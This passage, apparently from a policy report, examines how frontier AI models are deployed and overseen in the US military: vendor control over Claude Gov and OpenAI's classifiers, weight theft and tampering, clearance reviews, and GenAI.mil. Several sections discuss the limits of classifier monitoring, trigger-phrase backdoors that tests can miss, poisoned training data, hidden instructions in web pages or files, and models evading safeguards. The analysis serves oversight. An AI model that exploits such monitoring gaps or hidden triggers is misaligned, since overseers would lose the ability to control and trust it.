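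| Government cloud region | The vendor and the cloud company | The customer; the cloud company's machines handle the text | The vendor supplies them and the cloud company installs them | The cloud company; the customer can disconnect |
| Sealed copy | The government or its contractor; the vendor keeps the original | Whoever runs the server | The vendor supplies them and the government approves them | Whoever runs the server |
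| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | The unit that runs the copy | The unit, if it chooses | The unit |

Deployments do not always fit one row of the table. Anthropic had no access to Claude on the Pentagon's systems, but the model reached users through other companies' platforms. OpenAI has tried to keep its controls as a vendor inside a classified cloud.

### What Anthropic could see and control in Claude Gov

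The fullest public description of a military deployment comes from court declarations by two Anthropic executives, chief science officer Jared Kaplan and head of public sector Thiyagu Ramasamy. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on the declarations in her August 2026 order. By their account, Anthropic trains Claude Gov, delivers it to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and has no further role in the deployment. Officers use the model through a partner's platform, so their questions and the model's answers don't pass through Anthropic.

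The commercial version of Claude has three protections: training that teaches the model to behave as intended, software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes step in as it happens, and a usage policy that customers accept. On Claude Gov, the software gives each prompt a risk score and records it, but cannot block a request or affect the answer. Anthropic cannot see the scores, so they are useful only if someone on the government's side or at the partner company reads them.

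Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which Lin called "a purely contractual limit". If an analyst had used Claude Gov to sift Americans' phone records in bulk, no Anthropic filter would have blocked it and the company would not have known. Its remedy would have been to complain or sue afterwards.

Training is a separate matter, and explains how the D.C. Circuit could take a different view of the same product. In the court's September opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude". For example, Anthropic has trained the model not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and to follow a written constitution that weighs helpfulness against harm. These trained behaviors are part of the weights, so every copy of the model has them, including one on a sealed network.

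Lin's order describes a case in 2025 in which the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), possibly because they concerned pathogens. Anthropic and its partners then worked to adapt the service to the agency's needs. Lin found no evidence that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or was unhappy with the fix.

A model can refuse an order even on a network its maker cannot reach, but Anthropic would have to train it to refuse beforehand. To make it refuse to help with a particular raid, Anthropic would have to guess what the requests would look like. Training is also a poor way to enforce the two limits at the center of the dispute. For example, a prompt that asks Claude to match names against travel records seldom reveals whether the people are Americans or whether a court has approved the search.

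Anthropic's inability to see how customers use its model may have made the quarrel worse. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record described Anthropic raising concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology in the January 3 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The episode made Emil Michael fear that Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Without a view of customers' use, a company can learn of such an operation only from its partners or the news, and customers are likely to take its questions as objections.

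Only the government and its contractors could switch Claude off, and in February they began to, without needing Anthropic's help. On the day of the president's order, the General Services Administration announced that it was suspending every Anthropic model on USAi, its AI platform for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon's six-month removal was slower because other software there depended on Claude.

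### How the backdoor claim fell away

Michael's March 2 memorandum relied largely on the idea that Anthropic could change a running model. Besides deliberate interference, he warned of "drift", in which Claude would "degrade as new data is introduced" by the company. Lin found nothing in the government's record explaining how Anthropic could technically do any of this.

In a court declaration on March 17, Michael still thought it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, omitted this claim and addressed only the risk in new versions of the model. By the time both sides asked for a final ruling, government lawyers were writing that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern".

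Ramasamy had told the court that deployed Claude models are static, meaning they cannot change on their own, and that Anthropic cannot reach them to alter them or shut them down. This agrees with how language models work, since a deployed model does not learn from its users and its weights stay the same however many questions it answers. A static model's answers can still get worse as the world changes, which engineers call drift. For example, a model trained before a new helicopter entered service will know little about it. Drift happens without any action by the vendor, and the usual fix is a new version of the model.

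Ramasamy works for Anthropic, which expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue if the Pentagon's measures stood, so his word alone would not be enough. But the government and its contractors run the machines, and could have refuted him with a single connection log showing Anthropic reaching a deployed model. The government offered no such evidence. Michael mentioned an audit of the Anthropic software already in use, and government lawyers never claimed that the audit had turned up any wrongdoing. Together, this is strong evidence against a backdoor in the copies on Pentagon systems. It does not cover contractors who use Claude on Anthropic's own servers, for instance to write software that they later sell to the military, because there the company has all the control that vendors usually have.

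### Dependence on updates

The government's remaining argument concerned the next version of Claude. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. It trains a new model, and the customer replaces the old one completely. Before a new model goes into use, the cloud providers and the Pentagon run their own security tests. They also give it realistic tasks and compare its answers with reference results from models and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise this testing. Because the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, Lin did not consider the possibility of a flawed future version an emergency.

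Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao gave more weight to the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic. The April order had noted that the Pentagon relied on the company for regular updates. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch, and the majority replied in the September ruling that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version. The judges wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

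The Pentagon may refuse a new version, but the disadvantages of refusing grow over time. An old model has no training data on recent events, lacks fixes for tricks that people have found since it was trained, and falls behind the models that other countries use. A vendor that supplies every replacement therefore has some influence even if it has no access to the copy in use.

How much the Pentagon should worry about a new version of a model depends on what its tests can catch. If the new version gives a dangerous answer to one ordinary request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has only about a 10 percent chance of producing that answer at least once (1 − 0.9999^1000). A 95 percent chance would require about 30,000 prompts, and a person or another program would have to judge every reply. A broad change is much easier to find. If the new version refuses one targeting question in five, a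 hundred such questions will almost certainly reveal it. If someone planted a flaw to appear only after a particular phrase, a test of any size could miss it if the prompts left that phrase out.

At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", Bloomberg Government reported. Testing can't rule that out for any frontier model. As a simple precaution, the Pentagon can keep the old model, which is a file, run it beside the new one for some weeks, and go back to it if the new one doesn't work as intended. A customer who uses a model on the vendor's servers can do this only while the vendor keeps the old version running.

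The majority accepted that the secretary could choose "a clean break" over the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining each contractor's use of Claude. Yet Lin cited news reports from around mid-April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos, a new Anthropic model. Officials there seem to have thought they could manage the risk of a new version, at least for some purposes.

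### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI took the opposite approach in its classified deployment. It keeps the model in the cloud and off "edge devices", such as a drone's onboard computer. It also runs what it calls its safety stack, over which it says it keeps full discretion. The stack includes classifiers that OpenAI can update without retraining the model. The company also promised not to supply versions without safety training.

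In this design, an officer's request would go to the classified cloud, where OpenAI's classifiers can examine it before or after the model answers. OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. Its public description does not specify whether a flagged request is blocked immediately or only sent to a reviewer, which matters to an officer who needs a quick answer. If a classifier mistakenly blocks a lawful request during an operation, the officer has to find someone at OpenAI who can lift the block. Michael had complained about that kind of phone call when Anthropic proposed it.

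The design gives OpenAI more power than Anthropic had. OpenAI has said it could end the contract if the government broke its terms. Doing so could disrupt the government's use of the model, which depends on a service that OpenAI helps run. If Anthropic had withdrawn, the copies of Claude on Pentagon systems would have kept working.

OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for the same customer, and each criticized the other's approach. OpenAI wrote that other labs had reduced or removed their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies, which fairly describes much of Claude Gov. Amodei told his staff in a memo that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater", according to a press report that Lin quoted.

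The classifiers are probably more useful than Amodei allowed and less useful than OpenAI claimed. A classifier can detect a blunt request to pick people for a strike, but from the text alone it can hardly determine whether an officer will review the resulting list, or whether the "subjects" in a spreadsheet live in the United States. OpenAI's cleared staff can look into doubtful cases, but only a small share of them if many commands use the system. OpenAI said of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that it was "confident that this cannot happen." The cloud-only rule supports that confidence for weapons that must work without a connection, but much less so for surveillance, which an analyst can do in the cloud.

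### Vendor access as a safeguard and as a way in

A vendor that can see requests sometimes catches what its customers miss. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations. Anthropic noticed the activity because the group was using accounts on its service, and it banned those accounts. An insider who misused a sealed copy of Claude would have to get past only the government's own monitors. A vendor is also better placed to notice faults. With millions of users, it may see the same strange answer a thousand times in a day, while a classified unit may see it once and attribute it to the question.

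An intruder can use the same connections. Someone who took over a vendor's release process could send an altered model to every customer, and someone who reached the logs could read what the military was asking about. Someone who controlled the classifiers could block every request that mentioned a certain port without changing the model.

OpenAI's classified deployment reduces these risks. Breaking into the company's ordinary office network would not give an intruder access to the classified cloud, and the staff who work in that cloud hold clearances. But classifiers have to be updated quickly to stay useful. When people find a new way around one, the vendor wants to ship a fix the same day, whereas the Pentagon can spend weeks testing a new model. Each fix has to be brought into the classified cloud, so responding faster to misuse means more transfers and less time to inspect them.

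A sealed copy removes both this route and the vendor's help. The government then needs its own people to read the risk scores, investigate odd answers and report faults to the vendor without revealing secrets. It can also divide the rights more finely than either company did. A vendor's cleared staff could read flagged requests but not block them, or could propose new filters that take effect only after a government engineer approves them. Either arrangement would slow the vendor down without letting it block a lawful order.

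### Theft and tampering of government-held copies

Every copy of a model is another set of files someone could steal. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Limiting outgoing network traffic is a sensible defense, because sending a terabyte at one megabit per second would take about three months. But someone at the server with a fast portable drive could copy it in under an hour.

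*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a RAND Corporation report, lists 38 ways to steal weights and proposes five levels of security against them, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. Military networks already have guarded buildings, cleared staff and few routes to the internet, but they also add places from which weights could be stolen. A model that runs on three classified networks has three groups of administrators with access to it, and an enemy could capture a drone with a copy on board. OpenAI gives autonomous weapons as its reason for keeping its models off such devices, but the rule also prevents its weights from being captured this way.

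A company cannot take back stolen model weights the way it can reset stolen passwords. The maker may have trained the stolen version to refuse fewer requests than the public one. The thief can also test it in private for as long as it takes to find inputs that make it fail, and some of those inputs may also make the copy the military is still using fail.

Tampering requires write access to the stored weights, which administrators usually have. An administrator could replace the file with a slightly retrained one, and users might not notice. The standard defense is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the whole file that changes if any of its trillion numbers does. This is easy to check for a static copy, whose fingerprint should stay the same. Customers of a vendor-hosted model have no fixed fingerprint to compare against, because the vendor may change the model at any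 time for good reasons.

The fingerprint has to come from someone other than the person with access to the file, who could otherwise tamper with the file and supply a new fingerprint to match. The vendor is well placed to do this, because it has the original weights and doesn't need access to the classified copy. A matching fingerprint proves only that the file is the one the vendor made, so it gives no protection if the vendor's copy was bad. It also doesn't cover the standing instructions and filters around the model, which an administrator can edit without touching the weights, so those need separate checks.

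### Microsoft's digital escorts

The people who maintain the computers a model runs on can matter as much as the people who made it. Renee Dudley's July 2025 ProPublica article *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems that held sensitive unclassified data at IL4 and IL5. Pentagon rules limited the hands-on work to US persons, so Microsoft worked through "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who acted as intermediaries between the engineers and the systems.

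An engineer abroad described a job, such as changing a firewall setting or installing a fix. The escort then connected to the government cloud and carried it out, sometimes by pasting in commands the engineer had written. Many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised, and some earned little more than the minimum wage. They could confirm who had asked for a change but often could not tell what a script would do.

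Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received training, and that it had further internal reviews. Within days of the article, it stopped using engineers in China for the Pentagon's cloud. In August, Hegseth sent the company a formal letter of concern and ordered an outside audit of the program, including the code that Chinese engineers had submitted. In September, the Pentagon barred cloud companies from using staff in adversary countries and required records of what other foreign engineers do. No public evidence links the escort program to a break-in.

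The program satisfied the Pentagon's personnel rule because an American was at the keyboard. A clearance is evidence that a person is trustworthy, but not that they can read code. The same problem could arise wherever cleared staff install updates that someone else wrote, including new versions of a model or its filters on a classified network. An escort who cannot follow a firewall script is unlikely to notice code that copies the model's weights.

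## How an AI tool is cleared to run on a military network

Before staff can use an AI tool on a military network, the Pentagon reviews the security of the cloud the tool runs in, then the security of the tool itself. The Pentagon designed this review for ordinary software, and assessors treat a chatbot much as they would a payroll program. They look for ways an intruder could get in, and for data the tool can reach but shouldn't. Since 2025 the Pentagon has been trying to shorten the review because frontier models go out of date quickly.

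### Approving the cloud

Much of the cloud review happens outside the Pentagon. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), started in 2011, lets many agencies rely on one review of a cloud service. An independent assessor tests the service against a catalog of safeguards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. FedRAMP's most demanding level requires about 400 of them. Assessors check, for example, who can enter the data center, how administrators log in, whether the service encrypts stored files, and how fast the company fixes known flaws.

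For military use, DISA adds requirements that grow stricter with the impact level, and then issues a provisional authorization. It is provisional because it covers only the cloud service, and a unit that wants to run a tool there still needs an authorization decision for the tool. FedRAMP covers only unclassified data, so clouds for Secret information need a separate review.

### The authority to operate

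A senior official, called the authorizing official, approves each tool by signing an authority to operate (ATO). By signing, the official accepts whatever risk remains, so one named person is accountable for it.

Suppose an air base wants an AI assistant that reads inspection reports and ranks helicopters for repair. The team that will run it describes how sensitive the data is, chooses the safeguards that apply, and gathers evidence that they work. An assessor checks that only maintenance staff can log in, that the assistant's account can open the inspection database but not alter it, and that the logs reach the base's security staff. Scanning tools compare the software on the server with public lists of known flaws. The team then lists every weakness it hasn't fixed, with a date for fixing each one. An official can then approve the tool, approve it with conditions, allow only a test, or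 refuse.

This review is good at limiting what a tool may read, write and run, and those limits help even when the model itself causes the problem.

### Reuse and monitoring

When two military offices want to use the same product, the second can accept the evidence from the first one's review and examine only what differs, an arrangement the Pentagon calls reciprocity. This can save months of duplicate review, though an official in the second office still has to sign the approval. Reciprocity works well for servers, which are equally secure whoever uses them, but less well for permissions. If an Army office used a chat assistant to draft letters and a Navy office wants to connect it to ammunition records, the Army office's evidence doesn't cover the new connection.

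Approval also commits the team to continuous monitoring. Cloud companies must scan their systems regularly, report new flaws and security incidents, flag significant changes, and have an assessor retest part of the safeguards each year. But a new version of a model can answer questions differently while running on the same servers, through the same accounts, and producing the same scan results.

### What the security review leaves out

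None of these steps measures how well a model answers. Scanners check software against public lists of known flaws, so they can detect that the program that loads the weights is out of date, but not that the model confuses two kinds of rotor blade. Assessors also don't examine the model's training documents, so they wouldn't know if someone had added false ones.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute gave an example in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, published in August 2025. xAI's model Grok had recently praised Adolf Hitler, which Khlaaf attributed to a change xAI's own staff had made to the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. Such a change does not alter the servers, accounts or software versions.

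An authorizing official can ask for tests of the model before signing, and parts of the Pentagon do test models. The court record in the Anthropic case describes trials of new Claude versions on realistic tasks. Those trials are separate from the security review, and a tool can receive every security approval without them.

### Software Fast Track and the 30-day aim

In spring 2025 Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, announced Software Fast Track, an effort to replace much of the paperwork behind an ATO. Vendors would submit a list of the components in their software and an outside assessor's findings. Automated tools would review both so that an official could grant a provisional approval quickly. Component lists, which became more common after the SolarWinds intrusion, would help identify which products contained a flawed program for loading a model's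 weights, but they don't show how the model behaves.

Hegseth went further in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, the same memorandum that demanded "any lawful use" terms. He told CDAO to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He listed ATOs, testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. He also called for rapid reuse of ATOs and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into law. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that a model doesn't always behave as its makers and users intend.

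The memorandum ordered one check on model behavior, giving CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" because Hegseth wanted models without ideological tuning. A model could meet those benchmarks and still make other errors, such as ranking the wrong helicopter first.

Thirty days leaves some room for testing if enough people do it. To be fairly sure of catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies, reviewers would have to judge 30,000 replies. At two minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, or about a month's work for six people, and it would cover only one kind of task. Testing could also start earlier. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the administration's newer approach includes a government review of models before public release, which leaves time to repair flaws. If the Pentagon received the results, it would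 have a head start on its own tests.

The Pentagon has fewer independent testers than it used to. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee tests of whether weapons and other systems work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office reduced to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, saying some of its functions were redundant. Khlaaf described this as cutting the office in half. The office mainly oversees large acquisition programs, so the cut matters more for models that become part of major command or weapon systems than for a chat tool, which the office might never have reviewed.

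### ChatGPT's route to GenAI.mil

ChatGPT's arrival on GenAI.mil shows how long clearance can take. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the plan on February 9. In mid-June, a company official expected a launch in "early July", according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026). The military version, ChatGPT Mil, went live on August 31, 203 days after the announcement.

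The Pentagon could not give its staff accounts on the commercial service because its staff work with controlled unclassified information. A defense official told Nextgov/FCW that the military version had to run in a separate environment (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). What staff enter stays in that environment and is not used to train models, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (2026).

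A former defense official who had taken part in such work called the process "arduous". The team has to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask of it. While DISA builds the environment, the NSA looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. The search for ways out is the closest this process comes to testing the model's behavior, but it tests whether the environment would contain the model and doesn't check whether its answers are correct.

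The seven months ChatGPT Mil took can't be compared directly with the 30-day aim, because ChatGPT Mil was a new product that needed a new environment, while many of the models the aim covers will replace older ones in environments the Pentagon has already approved. The time OpenAI takes to put its next model into ChatGPT Mil will be a fairer comparison. It is also unclear how much of the seven months went to security checks and how much to finding computers or settling other matters.

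Other models have taken longer. Microsoft needed 18 months to bring GPT-4 to the government's secure cloud, according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. The Pentagon had agreed to add Grok to GenAI.mil around December 2025, but Grok arrived on the same day as ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

The Department of War launched ChatGPT Mil with a limited set of features and said in its launch statement that others would follow. Having fewer features shortens the first review, but any later feature that can write data or run actions calls for a new review of the tool's permissions.

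### Whether to test longer

Critics objected to the pace before Hegseth set the 30-day goal. After CDAO made awards to four AI companies in July 2025, DefenseScoop asked how the office had vetted their models. A defense official said the Pentagon would assess risks during prototyping and was "exercising risk management practices", but declined to give details.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called the answer a missed opportunity to explain how the Pentagon would test the models. He is happy for staff to experiment, but for operational use he wants the companies to share their internal test results and the government to run its own tests. He also said that access to a model's raw weights would let the government do much more than it can by only using the model.

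Khlaaf said that proper testing takes much longer than the Pentagon had spent on the four awards, and that commercial models would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems. She also worries about office work, because small errors in routine documents can accumulate and reach the people who make decisions in combat. She warned that someone could plant hidden behavior in a commercial model that appears only in particular circumstances, and the security review has no step that looks for it.

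Officials answer that fielding AI slowly is also dangerous. Emil Michael argued in a press release quoted by ExecutiveGov that "speed defines victory in the AI era". He also said that the Pentagon had never used AI to its full potential, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. On this view, a military that spends a year testing will face an enemy with better models, a disadvantage that won't appear in any test report.

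Shanahan was sure that people in the Pentagon were already using commercial chatbots without permission. He meant this as a warning, but it is also another argument for faster reviews, because a long review may lead more people to put their work into tools that nobody in the Pentagon has checked.

That is a good reason to clear a drafting assistant quickly, since its user can read the draft and fix it, but a weaker reason for quickly clearing a model that summarizes intelligence, because the reader may have no other way to check the summary. Hegseth's memorandum sets the same 30-day deadline for both. Varying the deadline by use would address much of the criticism and still get chat tools to staff quickly.

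### What Congress has put into law

Congress has started to address what the security review leaves out, mostly through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defense policy. The act for fiscal 2026 became law in December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarizes its AI sections. The ones below bear most on clearance.

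| Section | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1507 | The secretary may not eliminate certain cyber teams that support operational tests without a certification to Congress |
| 1512 | A security policy for all AI the Pentagon uses, covering poisoned training data, unauthorized access and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) |
| 1513 | Physical and cybersecurity requirements for buying AI systems |
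| 1521 | Deadlines for officials who handle ATOs for cloud services |
| 1533 | A team to write a framework for assessing models, with performance standards and testing procedures |
| 1534 | A task force to set up isolated environments for AI experiments |

These sections are in force, but most of them order the Pentagon to write rules, and they protect a network only once those rules exist. According to Legis1, the policy under section 1512 was due within 180 days, by June 2026. Section 1533 comes closest to requiring the missing test of behavior. It gives the Pentagon until 2028 to assess its major AI systems, and the team ends by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. If the Pentagon meets its 30-day aim, it will have replaced many of today's models before the first assessments are due. The Barrier Removal Board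 cannot waive these sections, because they are law, but it may be able to waive details the Pentagon adds when carrying them out.

The act also covers intelligence agencies. Section 6603 calls for policies on testing publicly available models in classified environments, including tests of their performance, safety and trustworthiness.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 was not yet law in the autumn of 2026. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a version that only a Senate committee had approved. The House Armed Services Committee's draft would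 create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and it has a section on a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

A separate Senate bill would require much more from the companies. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed it in the autumn. Vincent (2026) described its terms in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to disclose who can access their model weights and report cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took unrequested actions. However, a company that cannot monitor its model on a classified network may be the last to learn of such cases. Companies would also have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours and a serious vulnerability within seven days, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

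## GenAI.mil, the department-wide chat platform

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025, with a pop-up message on Pentagon computers. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) reports that some employees suspected a cybersecurity test until posters and an email from Hegseth confirmed that it was real. Hegseth told everyone in the department to start using the platform at once. By September 2026, more than half of the department's roughly three million people had logged in at least once.

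### Who can log in, and to what

Users need a Common Access Card, the military's smart identity card, and a connection to the unclassified network. Service members, civilian employees and many contractors have both. The card requirement keeps out someone who has only a stolen password, but it does not keep out insiders.

The platform opened with one model, Google's Gemini for Government. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, a version of xAI's model, joined it on August 31, 2026. Vincent reported that the Pentagon had originally planned to include Claude but dropped it because of the dispute with Anthropic. Users choose a model for each task. One defense official told Nextgov/FCW that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for work on text. The vendors also update their models. Google supplied a newer Gemini in April, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil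 as usage soars* (2026). ChatGPT Mil opened with GPT-5.4 Terra, which OpenAI was already preparing to replace with version 5.6.

Staff may enter controlled unclassified information up to IL5. According to Olness (2026), *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research*, a briefing for the Pentagon office that maintains technical standards, the rules bar personal and health information as well as anything classified. This is stricter than IL5 requires, since DISA allows personnel records even at IL4. A green banner at the top of the page shows what users may share, but it can't stop a clerk from uploading a roster full of Social Security numbers.

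### The tools it displaced

Before GenAI.mil, the military services had their own smaller chatbots. The Air Force Research Laboratory built NIPRGPT, named after the military's unclassified network, as an experiment for the Air Force and Space Force. The Army blocked it to have "guardrails in place for how we're doing AI for real", according to an official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. The Army began developing its own chatbot, CamoGPT, in late 2023 and first deployed it in spring 2024.

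The Air Force has since retired NIPRGPT. The Marine Corps and the Air Force adopted GenAI.mil early in 2026, and five of the six military branches had done so by March, according to Google's announcement *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026). Task & Purpose reported that Army doctrine writers, who once used CamoGPT, now use commercial models on GenAI.mil because the platform may hold more sensitive information.

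The platform is also taking over older software such as GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents. The CDAO closed the stand-alone version on June 26 and began moving its data into GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini (CDAO, 2026). An officer who wants to know what a travel regulation allows may now get a model's explanation of the rule instead of a list of documents.

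Air & Space Forces Magazine describes GenAI.mil as the only approved AI platform. That is probably true only of general office work on the unclassified network, because in August Olness was still recommending another tool, Ask Sage, for classified work.

### Files, projects and agents

File upload is probably the most useful feature beyond plain chat. When someone uploads a 300-page equipment standard and asks about vibration testing, the software searches the file for passages that match the question and sends them to the model with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The passages make an answer from the document much more likely, but a model can still misread them, miss a relevant page or fall back on its training, so Olness overstates the effect when he says that it restricts the model to the uploaded text. He does advise checking the citations and searching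 the original by hand.

Gemini can also check its answers against Google Search. The Department of War claimed in its launch announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), that this "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", or invented facts. Search helps with events after the model's training, but web pages can be wrong, and a page or an uploaded file can contain hidden instructions aimed at the model.

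Other features store work for reuse. A project in ChatGPT Mil keeps the files and conversations from a job that lasts months. Users can set up customized versions of ChatGPT for repeated chores such as travel forms, and Grok has "playbooks" that record how an office does a task.

Agent Designer, which Google added on March 10, 2026, is the platform's most advanced feature. A user describes a task in ordinary language, answers some questions, and receives an assistant that can carry out several steps and be shared with colleagues. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* suggests building agents that write after-action reports, turn images into memos or analyze financial data.

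By mid-April, users had built more than 103,000 agents and run them in about 1.1 million sessions, a Pentagon official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026). A session is one person using one agent once. The average was about 11 sessions per agent, but a popular agent can have thousands in a week, so most of the others must have had very few. The official put the current rate at 180,000 sessions a week, down from an average of more than 220,000 since launch, so interest had probably eased after the first rush. Many of the agents were likely experiments that their makers soon dropped.

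### Counting the users

Officials have counted GenAI.mil's users in several ways, and reports often confuse them.

The most commonly reported figure is the number of people who have used the platform at least once. It had passed one million by February 9, two months after launch, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. It was above 1.6 million on June 26, by CDAO's count, and almost 1.7 million on July 2, according to Kelley (2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

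Far fewer people use GenAI.mil every day than have ever used it. On September 22, James Mazol, a deputy to Emil Michael, said that 1.7 million people "have used" GenAI.mil and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Michael had said in June that 1.5 million were "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*). His number fits the running total of people who had ever logged in, so he probably misdescribed it.

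Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the highest figure, attributing it to a top Pentagon official. This weekly figure exceeds Mazol's total for all users to date, which is impossible if both are current counts of distinct people. Mazol's total matches the July count and may have been out of date, particularly if ChatGPT and Grok attracted new users in September. The weekly figure may also count some people more than once, such as those who tried all three models.

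The official baseline is also doubtful. Michael said there were 80,000 AI users in December 2025, while Mazol gave the same number for the start of the administration, nearly a year earlier. That figure looks low for either date, because CamoGPT alone had 75,000 users, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence*. Growth has been very fast, but the baseline probably exaggerates it.

### What the platform can touch

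In September, a US official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil had no API access, agents or link to email. The complaint was only partly right, because the Pentagon had opened Agent Designer to the entire workforce in March. The official probably meant agents that act in other programs.

The remark about APIs also seems to conflict with Olness, who told engineers in August that agents on GenAI.mil can connect directly to the APIs of the War Data Platform. The platform, formerly called Advana, is the Pentagon's central store of logistics, finance, personnel and readiness data. Both can be right, because the official could not get an API that would let a unit's own software send requests to the models on GenAI.mil, while Olness described a connection that lets those models fetch records from other systems.

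It is unclear how many people have the connection between GenAI.mil and the data platform. Olness calls several of his examples "visionary" but also says that the link "is happening now". His briefing is weaker evidence than an official briefing would normally be because he drafted it with AI (the prompt is on a backup slide). The connection most likely exists for some users but falls short of what he promises in the slides.

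| Right | What GenAI.mil appears to have in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Read data | Uploaded files, web pages, policy documents and, for some users, War Data Platform records |
| Write data | Drafts and files inside the platform, which a person then copies elsewhere |
| Run actions | Several steps in a row inside the platform |
| Change the model | Vendors supply new versions, and the Pentagon admits them |
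| Stop the model | The Pentagon can remove a model from the portal |

Of the models' permissions, read access is the most likely to expand. According to Olness, a model gets the permissions of the person using it, so it cannot open a dataset that person isn't allowed to see. This is a good rule, but it applies to one dataset at a time, and records that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. For example, spare-parts orders might show where a unit is going when combined with fuel deliveries and leave schedules. An analyst might need days to make that connection, while a model could make it in one answer, which would then be on an unclassified network.

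The Pentagon also wants to bring frontier models to more sensitive networks. CDAO's Andrew Mapes said in May that it was working to extend GenAI.mil to IL6 and IL7, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Mazol talked in September about putting frontier models on the Secret and Top Secret networks and into special access programs, which restrict information further.

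Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, said the same day that the department was reconsidering how it integrates agents. He worried about a shortage of computing power, which may slow the plans more than any security rule. In November the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and promised that its existing programs would continue "uninterrupted". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office had removed basic details about its priorities and structure from its website. The removal will make it harder for outsiders to learn when GenAI.mil is given a new permission.

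### From a draft to an order

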